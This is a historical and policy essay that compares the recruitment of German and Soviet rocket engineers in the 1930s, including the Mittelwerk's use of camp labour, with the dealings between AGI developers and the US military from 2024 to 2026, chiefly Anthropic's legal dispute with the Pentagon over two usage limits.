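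Estimates of the death toll depend on which deaths are included. Petersen, relying on a 1970 German study, gives perhaps 20,000 for the whole camp complex. That figure includes about 1,500 prisoners killed by British bombs at Nordhausen in April 1945, prisoners the SS judged unfit for work and sent to the gas chambers at Auschwitz and Majdanek, and prisoners murdered by guards during the camp's evacuation. Historians who count only the deaths they can tie to the V-2 usually arrive at 10,000 or more. By these estimates, between three and six prisoners died for each V-2 the Army fired in combat.

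The engineers had some say in what happened to the prisoners. Rudolph and others set the pace of assembly and checked its quality. A Mittelwerk memo of 22 June 1944 required the staff to report saboteurs to the SS, which hanged prisoners based on these reports. According to Petersen, the engineers also favored skilled prisoners. Those who could wire or test a missile got easier work and better housing, while the engineers did nothing for those who dug tunnels or hauled materials. Foreign workers at Peenemünde had already been treated the same way.

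### The French physicist

Von Braun visited the Mittelwerk at least a dozen times. He told a West German court in 1969 that he had walked through the underground sleeping quarters, though he never admitted to seeing dead bodies. In *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003), Neufeld and Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who had worked under von Braun since 1943, discuss what von Braun tried to do about the conditions there.

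Historians argue over a letter von Braun wrote on 15 August 1944 to Albin Sawatzki, a director of the Mittelwerk. Sawatzki had suggested putting technically trained prisoners to work in a new workshop and had introduced von Braun to one of them, a French physics professor named Charles Sadron. Von Braun replied that he had gone to the Buchenwald concentration camp, looked for other suitable prisoners and arranged with the commandant for their transfer to the Mittelwerk. He asked for more floor space so the workshop could finish its test equipment by 1 September. He also suggested privileges for Sadron, such as civilian clothes, to make him more willing to work independently.

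Stuhlinger remembered von Braun telling him that summer that Sadron's situation "really burns me up". By Stuhlinger's account, von Braun could not help the prisoners in general, so he planned to form the group at the Mittelwerk and then have it moved to Peenemünde, where conditions were better. Visitors to the Mittelwerk were strictly forbidden to talk about what they had seen, on penalty of becoming prisoners themselves.

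Neufeld accepts that parts of this are true. Sadron wrote in 1947 that von Braun had been almost generous to him and had tried several times to improve his conditions, without success. Neufeld calls this by far the strongest evidence in von Braun's favour. But the letter mentions only a workshop in the tunnels and says nothing about moving anyone to Peenemünde. In any case, the SS would not have released the men from camp prisoner status, and von Braun must have known it. Stuhlinger was also writing almost sixty years later, and had co-written a friendly biography of von Braun.

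The letter is consistent with wanting to help Sadron or with only wanting test equipment, because even someone trying to help him would have had to justify it to Sawatzki in terms of missile production. The motive made little difference to the prisoners from Buchenwald. Neufeld thinks the transfer probably took place but cannot prove it. If it did, von Braun had some of these prisoners sent to one of the worst camps in Germany because he needed their skills.

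Sadron, a prisoner who could have expected to die in the camp, "bluntly" refused the offer of a job on the missile, in his own word. Stuhlinger recalled von Braun saying that the professor did not want better treatment than his fellow prisoners. Hardly anyone on von Braun's own staff is known to have refused to work on the missile.

### Why the engineers went along

Petersen attributes the engineers' consent to professional ambition, life in the group, military pressure and fear. Most would have gone to the front if the missile programme had not employed them, so they were delighted to get the job. The work was new and exciting, and the move to the Mittelwerk brought some large promotions. At Peenemünde they had comfortable houses and so many parties and sports that many later remembered those years as the best of their lives. They worked to wartime deadlines. Fear grew later, particularly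 at the Mittelwerk, where Petersen finds the managers felt much more personally threatened.

He calls the engineers' shared dedication "transpolitical", meaning that it could be attached to almost any political programme and strengthen people's loyalty to that programme. An engineer at Peenemünde did not need to believe in Nazi ideas as long as he believed that the missile mattered more than anything else, including the people building it.

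Petersen also criticises the many historians who ask how people overcame their disgust at what they were doing, because the question assumes that they felt disgust. He thinks the engineers mostly did not see a moral problem. He disagrees less sharply with Neufeld, calling his own argument the "complementary converse" of Neufeld's. In Petersen's summary, Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* treats slave labour as something the Nazi system added to the programme rather than a rational choice by the engineers. The memo in which Rudolph asked for prisoners supports Petersen on this point.

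Petersen's account is less convincing on how far the engineers' beliefs mattered. Neufeld describes Stuhlinger as inwardly opposed to the regime, yet he worked on the missile's guidance system. If an opponent did the same job as a believer, the programme may not have needed its staff to identify with it, as long as they feared the front and found the work interesting. Petersen's explanation works better for Rudolph and the other managers, who had to make decisions about prisoners every day. But Rudolph had been a Nazi since 1931, long before life at Peenemünde could have influenced him.

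### The arrests at RNII

Soviet engineers were in most danger when they lost their patrons. RNII, the Moscow rocket institute, lost both its protectors in 1937. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister responsible for it, died in February, almost certainly by suicide. On 13 June Soviet citizens learned that the government had arrested Tukhachevsky, the institute's original patron, as an "enemy of the people" and executed him. According to RussianSpaceWeb, arrests inside the institute followed.

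The police arrested the institute's director, Ivan Kleimenov, and his deputy, Georgy Langemak, in autumn 1937 and shot both men in January 1938. They arrested Valentin Glushko in March. An engine explosion injured Korolev during a test on 29 May, and the police arrested him on 27 June, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Sergei Korolev*. Less than three weeks later, the institute's managers mothballed his rocket glider, and a rival team took it over.

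Korolev served part of his sentence in the camps of the Kolyma region, in the far north-east of Siberia. In September 1940 Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer and himself a prisoner, got him moved to a design bureau for imprisoned engineers (a *sharashka*). Korolev and Glushko later worked together in a sharashka at Kazan, on rocket engines for aircraft. In 1945, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Stalin sent Korolev to occupied Germany to study what was left of the V-2 programme.

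Tukhachevsky's fall explains why the institute came under suspicion, but not why the police chose these particular engineers. According to HistoryNet's profile of Korolev, someone anonymously denounced him and about half a dozen colleagues for sabotage. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Russian historians suspect Andrei Kostikov, who later ran the institute, of encouraging the arrests to advance his career. In a 2003 article on technology, conflict and terror, Siddiqi argues that quarrels inside the institute contributed to the denunciations.

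It is easy to see how that could have happened, since the engineers were already used to taking their technical disputes to officials. Once the police were looking for saboteurs, an engineer could describe a rival's failed test or choice of propellant as sabotage. Rockets often failed, so he did not need to invent much. Korolev's attack on the workshop's managers in January 1934 was already close in tone to a denunciation.

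The quarrels do not explain the purge itself, though. The police arrested people in institutes all over the country, including Tupolev, who had nothing to do with RNII. Within RNII, they arrested people from both sides of the quarrel. They shot Kleimenov and Langemak, who had favoured powder rockets and won the argument, and imprisoned Korolev and Glushko, who had worked on liquid fuel. Kostikov gained from the arrests, but that is weak evidence that he caused them, because somebody was bound to fill the vacant posts.

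According to RussianSpaceWeb, Korolev's demotion in 1934 saved his life, because Langemak took the deputy's post and died for holding it. That is plausible, since the police shot the two men at the top and imprisoned the section heads below them, but with so few cases it could also have been luck. Nobody in 1934 could have guessed that losing a fight over a workshop would leave Korolev better off. Langemak did not receive full official credit for his part in the Katyusha until 1991, when the Soviet government named him and Kleimenov Heroes of Socialist Labour.

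### When the choices ran out

Von Braun was almost entirely free to refuse the Army in 1932. He was twenty, his father was in the cabinet, and Nebel had just turned the same officers down without harm. He could not have known that Hitler would soon control the Army, but he knew he was joining an army. Rudolph had much less freedom when Dornberger hired him after August 1934, because he was out of work and the Army was the only place left to use his skills.

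It is hard to say whether an engineer could have left the rocket programme in 1937, because none of the leading men is known to have tried. Oberth's story about the concentration camp suggests that by about 1940 the authorities would not let someone with secret knowledge leave the country. Before the war, though, a rocket engineer could probably have stayed in Germany and moved to an ordinary firm if he gave up rockets. Riedel had made the opposite move, from such a firm into rocket work. After September 1939 an engineer who left the programme would have risked being sent to the front. Neufeld told Tedeschi that von Braun, who had 400 people working for him at twenty-five, "didn't want to quit."

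So the later choices were not all forced. Von Braun joined the Party to protect his career and the SS to spare the programme some trouble, and as far as anyone knows, nobody threatened him either time. He lost his freedom between 1940 and 1943, and by then he had made several choices he could have made differently. Neufeld writes that he had "sleep-walked into a Faustian bargain", which seems fair, though it makes von Braun sound more passive than he was. He managed thousands of people, bargained with ministers and changed his plans when they failed.

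Neufeld also told Tedeschi that von Braun had little or no power to help the prisoners and that it was dangerous to say much. He is right that von Braun had little or no power to stop the use of camp labour. But when von Braun and Rudolph wanted more missiles, they could recommend prisoners, select them and arrange their transfer. Dornberger and Speer had also shown that being indispensable could get a man out of a Gestapo cell. There is no sign that von Braun ever tried to use his influence to get the prisoners food, water or barracks. He may have been too frightened to try after his arrest in March 1944, but 3,000 of them had already died that winter.

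The Soviet engineers had the least choice. An enthusiast could stay out of RNII, as some of GIRD's members did, but he could not emigrate or find a private backer, and staying out did not protect him from the police. Until 1937, those who joined could argue about which rockets to build, but Korolev and Glushko were later imprisoned and had to build what their jailers asked for.

Von Braun got to choose again when he surrendered to the US Army in the Alps on 2 May 1945. Neufeld told HistoryNet that von Braun was "just ecstatic", because he thought the United States was the place to go on developing rockets. By then Hitler was dead and the SS could no longer hurt von Braun. This choice was not entirely free either, because he was a prisoner with a record to hide. Within months he went to work on missiles for another army.

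## What AGI developers and the US armed forces have agreed and disputed since 2024

The US armed forces hired von Braun after the Second World War and began buying from AGI developers about eighty years later. OpenAI and Google had written rules against military work, but both had withdrawn them by the time the Defense Department announced agreements with the two companies in 2025.

### Two companies withdraw their bans

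Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that the company had quietly deleted the plain ban on military use. The new rules still forbade customers to use the product to harm themselves or others, and gave weapons development as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, said the changes were meant to make the whole document clearer and easier to remember. According to The Decoder, he would not say whether the ban on harming others excluded military use in general, which left the scope of the new rule to OpenAI's interpretation.

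A week later, reports appeared that OpenAI was working on software for the Pentagon. By October, according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI was pitching its products to the military and had just hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir, a data-analysis firm with many military contracts. The new policy changed the purposes OpenAI's work could serve, so it falls under aims in the definition of capture. But OpenAI made the change itself, presumably because it wanted the military's business.

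Google's ban was older and followed staff protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, recounts that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Google withdrew both promises on 4 February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, the company cited a need to support the national security of "democracies".

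AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Politics may have affected when Google dropped its promise, but it can't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI had dropped its ban a year before Trump returned to office.

Between these two changes came a proposal much closer to capture. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The military ran that project in secret, and a close copy would give the government control of people, facilities, publications and aims.

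In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, argued against a secret military programme to develop AGI. They thought such a programme would lose the public's trust, as nuclear power had. They also expected AGI to be useful in many fields, so a state that kept it secret would waste most of its value. They preferred a public, civilian government programme like Apollo. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which would be about $100 billion today.

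### Contracts and commissions in 2025

The Defense Department did far less in 2025. On 14 July its digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. The department could spend up to $200 million on each award but did not promise to spend that much. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for military, intelligence and office work.

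The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would buy what companies already made. As a large customer, the department therefore gained some influence over the companies' aims, but the companies kept their staff and data centres.

A month earlier, on 13 June, the Army had sworn in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were to serve part-time as senior advisers on technical projects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Defence Connect's *American tech leaders inducted into US Army's Executive Innovation Corps* names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab.

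The Army commissioned three more technology executives, Dane Knecht, Serkan Piantino and Sam Pullara, on 10 June 2026, and Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reported that the Navy planned to do the same. The four officers commissioned in 2025 came from jobs in industry and owed the Army only part of their time, so the Army gained a small claim on a few people's time. Companies may also gain influence over the Army, since a company whose executive advises the Army can learn what it wants to buy.

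### What Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic had gone further into military work than its rivals before it fell out with the Pentagon. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the "Department of War".) The armed forces used its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

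Federal appeals judges date the military's first use of Anthropic's AI to 2024 (The Volokh Conspiracy: *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), while Anthropic's lawyers say it began in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers.

The dispute began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the department were negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

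Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle and to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable for them. He said the department had turned down an offer to work together on improving reliability.

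In a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

If so, the dispute was largely about who should decide. The department held that it must be free to use any tool it acquired for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not dictate operations. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, but regarded the two limits as broad exclusions, which his company had always had in its contracts. On surveillance, Parnell was talking about what the law forbids, while Amodei was worried about what it still allows.

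### The deadline and the ban

The department set a deadline of Friday 27 February. The day before, Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

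They are less contradictory than he suggested, because an army that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about the limits the supplier imposes. Still, using the Act to compel a developer would have been the clearest attempt yet to take control of a developer's aims. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed doing so.

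Anthropic did not give way, and told reporters that the department's latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune (2026). On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* places these events on the eve of the war between the United States and Iran.

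Weeks later, the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other systems. The seven-month withdrawal casts some doubt on the government's claim of an urgent threat, but software that thousands of people rely on takes time to replace.

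### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses. The company claimed three "red lines", Anthropic's two plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, and said its contract protected them better than Anthropic's had.

OpenAI's contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. It also lists limits, most of which refer to existing law. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department writes its own policy and could loosen it. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not widen what the department may do. The clause cites a 2023 directive by date, which supports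 OpenAI's reading for the testing rules, but the published wording on human control carries no date.

OpenAI relied more on how it supplied the model, which it runs in the cloud with its own safety software and does not install on devices such as drones. This helps it notice forbidden uses, which a written promise alone would not. A cloud model could in principle still send instructions to a weapon over a network, so the protection depends on OpenAI's filters and staff catching such uses.

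OpenAI soon got firmer terms on surveillance. An amendment of 2 March bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which was Amodei's example. Under the amendment, intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Within days of punishing Anthropic for keeping two limits, the department had thus accepted a written limit from OpenAI that was close to one of them. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. One possible reason is that OpenAI's limits were still framed in terms of lawful use, so the department did not have to concede that a supplier could forbid something legal.

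The contract left OpenAI in control of its facilities, but OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances were to work alongside the department. The government decides who holds a clearance, and people who hold one may not publish what they learn from secret work. The government therefore gained some control over these few employees and what they could publish.

Staff also moved from the Pentagon to OpenAI. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads the company's strategic work on national security. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI restated its three limits in July 2026 and said it backed legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

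### How the rest of the industry responded

OpenAI took on the kind of work Anthropic was losing, but it told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. More than 100 Google workers had already asked for similar limits on the military's use of Google's models, according to Fortune (2026). In March, beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth* (2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and other Google and OpenAI researchers had asked the court for permission to file in Anthropic's lawsuit.

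The Industry Trade Associations (2026) brief, filed in April, also supported Anthropic. The associations have a clear interest in the case, because their members sell to the government and could face the same label.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it under two different laws. In San Francisco, it challenged Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under a military procurement statute. In Washington, it asked the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to overturn the designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

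In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She rejected as "Orwellian" the idea that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. But Lin (2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers. In Washington, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

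Lin gave final judgment on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's evidence "slim". Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Lin found that the government had punished the company for what it said in public. An internal department memo had raised Anthropic's risk level because of its dealings with the press, and officials had complained of its "increasingly hostile manner". The dispute was mainly about aims, but the punishment for public statements meant that it also touched publications.

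Lin also rejected the government's technical argument that Anthropic might keep a hidden way into its models after delivering them. She found that the company had no such access on national security systems, and noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thought Lin had missed the point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Lin had answered that the department could simply stop buying Claude. That would not, however, have kept Claude out of the software that contractors build for the department. The government therefore had some reason to go further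 than cancelling its own contract, but much less reason to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the designation because Anthropic itself said that it builds restrictions into Claude. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered essential. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

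The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had it. Katsas was concerned with the model's design, which the company can change in the next version without hidden access. The rulings differ more on retaliation, since the majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its views.

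Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The split did not follow party lines, since all three judges were appointed by Republican presidents, Katsas and Rao by Trump and Henderson by George H. W. Bush.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The warning has some force, since many products contain limits that their makers chose. But the majority was worried about a supplier refusing uses that its customer considers lawful and necessary, which few suppliers do.

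The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast without a count of the similar rulings that the court let stand. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as still open that month.

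For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The appeal ruling does not bar Claude from other federal agencies, and Lin had found the wider measures illegal. Anthropic lost its military business but kept its staff, computers and two limits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeal ruling, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

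The accord had few deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by the end of December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. By then they must also announce how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and each company is to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

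The accord covers safety and does not address military use. The companies hire the auditors and appoint the committees, so the government gains no direct control of people or facilities. It also has no legal power to enforce the deadlines. Publications came up only as a side topic at the December meeting. The task force and the companies discussed AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography, the codes that protect banking and secret communications, and repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If officials decided that such a discovery was a threat, they would have a strong reason to ask a company not to publish it.

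## Which conditions of the 1930s hold for AGI developers

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 still chose their own staff, ran their own data centres and could turn down military work. Hardly any German rocket engineer had that much freedom by the end of 1934. The German Army got as far as it did because five conditions held at once, and the Soviet state had roughly the same ones in its favour:

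1. The armed forces had a need that no existing weapon met.
2. Nobody else would pay for the work on the scale it required.
3. The engineers could live with the buyer's aims while keeping their own.
4. The state could close off the alternatives by law, pressure or force.
5. The buyer could hire engineers one at a time and did not need their group's consent.

These conditions reinforced one another. Becker did not need Nebel because he could hire von Braun separately, and he could hire von Braun cheaply because nobody else was offering rocket engineers a salary. After 1933 the state no longer gave those who had refused a choice.

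| Condition | Germany | Soviet Union | United States, to 1941 | Britain, to 1939 | AGI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet military need | Yes | Partly: most commanders doubted rockets | Hardly, until aircraft needed shorter take-offs | No sign of one for the amateurs' work | Yes, but other customers share it |
| No other funder | Nearly in 1932, fully by 1936 | Yes | Only for large rockets | Yes | No |
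| Compatible aims | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Untested | Mostly, with limits |
| State can close the alternatives | From 1933 | Yes | No | Partly: an old law banned private tests | Partly |
| Engineers hired one by one | Yes | Partly: the state moved GIRD as a body | Little tried before the war | Untested | Companies more than engineers |

The United States and Britain had many rocket enthusiasts, but no armed force took over their groups in the 1930s. Neither government banned enthusiasts from working on rockets as a way to recruit them. In the Soviet Union, most commanders doubted rockets and the state still ended up owning GIRD, so we shouldn't expect every condition to hold fully.

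### A need that other customers share

In the 1930s only an army had any use for the A-4. The Pentagon is just as interested in AI. The former officials who backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing pointed to the department's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. By then the department had been treating Anthropic as a security risk for more than seven months. It had also argued in court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department would worry about that only if it expected to rely on the model.

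The Pentagon mostly wants what other customers want. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A model that can summarise a bank's documents can do the same for an intelligence agency, and an army that can buy such a model ready-made has less reason to own the laboratory. Becker set up his own workshop mainly to keep the work secret. If the Pentagon cared as much about secrecy, buying ready-made models might no longer be enough.

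Armies also act on needs that turn out to be imaginary. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the United States sped up its own programme. In 1961 analysts concluded that the Soviets had four. Fear of a Chinese AGI project could lead an American government to act in the same way, whether or not China was close to building AGI.

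### Revenue and defence money

The department's agreements of July 2025 allowed it to spend up to $200 million with each company. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $47 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Their combined annualised revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months.

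Later press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected that to $50 billion in October. The quarterly figures are a little firmer. From July to September, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, though the two companies have counted revenue differently in the past. At those rates, Anthropic takes in $200 million in just over a day, and OpenAI in just under two. By contrast, Becker's 1932 offer to Nebel equaled nearly three months of donations from Hückel, the VfR's steadiest donor.

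A company with large revenue can still depend on investors, however. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so it spent about $21 billion and needed investors to cover more than half. If they lost confidence, as Hückel and the other donors did in the Depression, a government might be the only funder willing to replace them. Anthropic is much safer, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

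The government may also become a part-owner of AI developers without rescuing them. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, while Anthropic stayed out. A small stake would give the government little say over what a company builds, but a large one could give it much more.

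Building the A-4 required an army's backing, but private investors can, at least for now, fund the training of very large AI models. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* finds that the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre project by OpenAI and its partners, roughly matches what the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost today in its peak year. Private funding might not be enough for the next step, because some forecasters expect data centres that cost a trillion dollars.

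### A noble story and a useful product

The engineers' aims are harder to measure than money. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short forum post from October 2024, is about people who may not notice whose aims they serve. Its pseudonymous writer was surprised to learn that the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. A friend then pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The writer wondered how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could tell themselves they were working on a great scientific endeavour.

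The writer had AI safety in mind. Many safety researchers hope to make AI safer through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of trained mathematical model behind ChatGPT. But a company that can see where its model is inefficient can also build a stronger one, so the researchers may be speeding up what they fear. The writer advised them to ask who will cite their work, because it is too easy to imagine someone using it well.

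Replies to the post challenged both halves of the comparison. On rockets, one reader pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles. NASA spent about as much on spacecraft, which are of little use for delivering bombs, and it tended to modify existing military rockets. Another reader thought the main purpose was to win over neutral countries by showing that the American system worked better. The writer conceded that most of NASA's work probably had no direct military use, but guessed that its budget would have been far smaller without the link to national security.

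The critics' account fits the history better here, since von Braun's team worked for the US Army before NASA existed. The description of the work as science came after the weapons and did little to hide their purpose.

Several readers doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a model much more capable. They thought researchers liked the field because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, or prepares them for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning. The writer later accepted that there were other explanations but mostly stood by the main claim. Neither side offered data on why researchers choose the field, so these views are informed opinion.

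The post also covers commercial use. It fits the German engineers badly, because nobody at Kummersdorf used a noble story to hide that they were building a weapon. The danger it describes seems greater for AI researchers, because the same general model goes to schools, banks and armies. Researchers can improve the model without ever thinking about who will use it or for what, whereas the engineers at Peenemünde were building a missile with a warhead.

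Most AGI developers can accept most of what the armed forces want. OpenAI and Google withdrew their bans on military work, and even Anthropic kept only two limits. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, might drop the one on autonomous weapons if the models became more reliable.

### Staff who speak together

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.) There is no sign that German or Soviet rocket engineers did anything like it. Nebel's colleagues do not seem to have objected to weapons, and later nobody at Peenemünde could safely have organised a petition.

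The letter's title is about the speed of development, not the armed forces, so the letter is weak evidence about military work. But it shows that staff at rival companies can act together. Staff have also influenced military work directly, as Google's did over Project Maven in 2018.

That success lasted about seven years, until Google withdrew its promise not to develop weapons. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* describes a worse failure. In the Franck Report, nuclear physicists at the University of Chicago warned of an arms race and urged the American government not to use the atomic bomb as a weapon. By then they had already given the government everything it needed, and it dropped the bomb on two cities.

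AI researchers can still threaten to leave, and that threat is the main reason a letter from them can influence a company. An unhappy engineer at one company can move to another and do the same work. German rocket engineers lost that option when the Army closed the other groups, and AI researchers would lose it too if the companies merged into a single national project.

### What the state could close

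The broadest legal tool for closing the field is the Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic. The president can use it to make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and to control who gets essential materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out how that might work for AI. If the government reserved the necessary computing power for its own project, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. It could do this without owning any AI company, just as the German Army never had to own the Raketenflugplatz.

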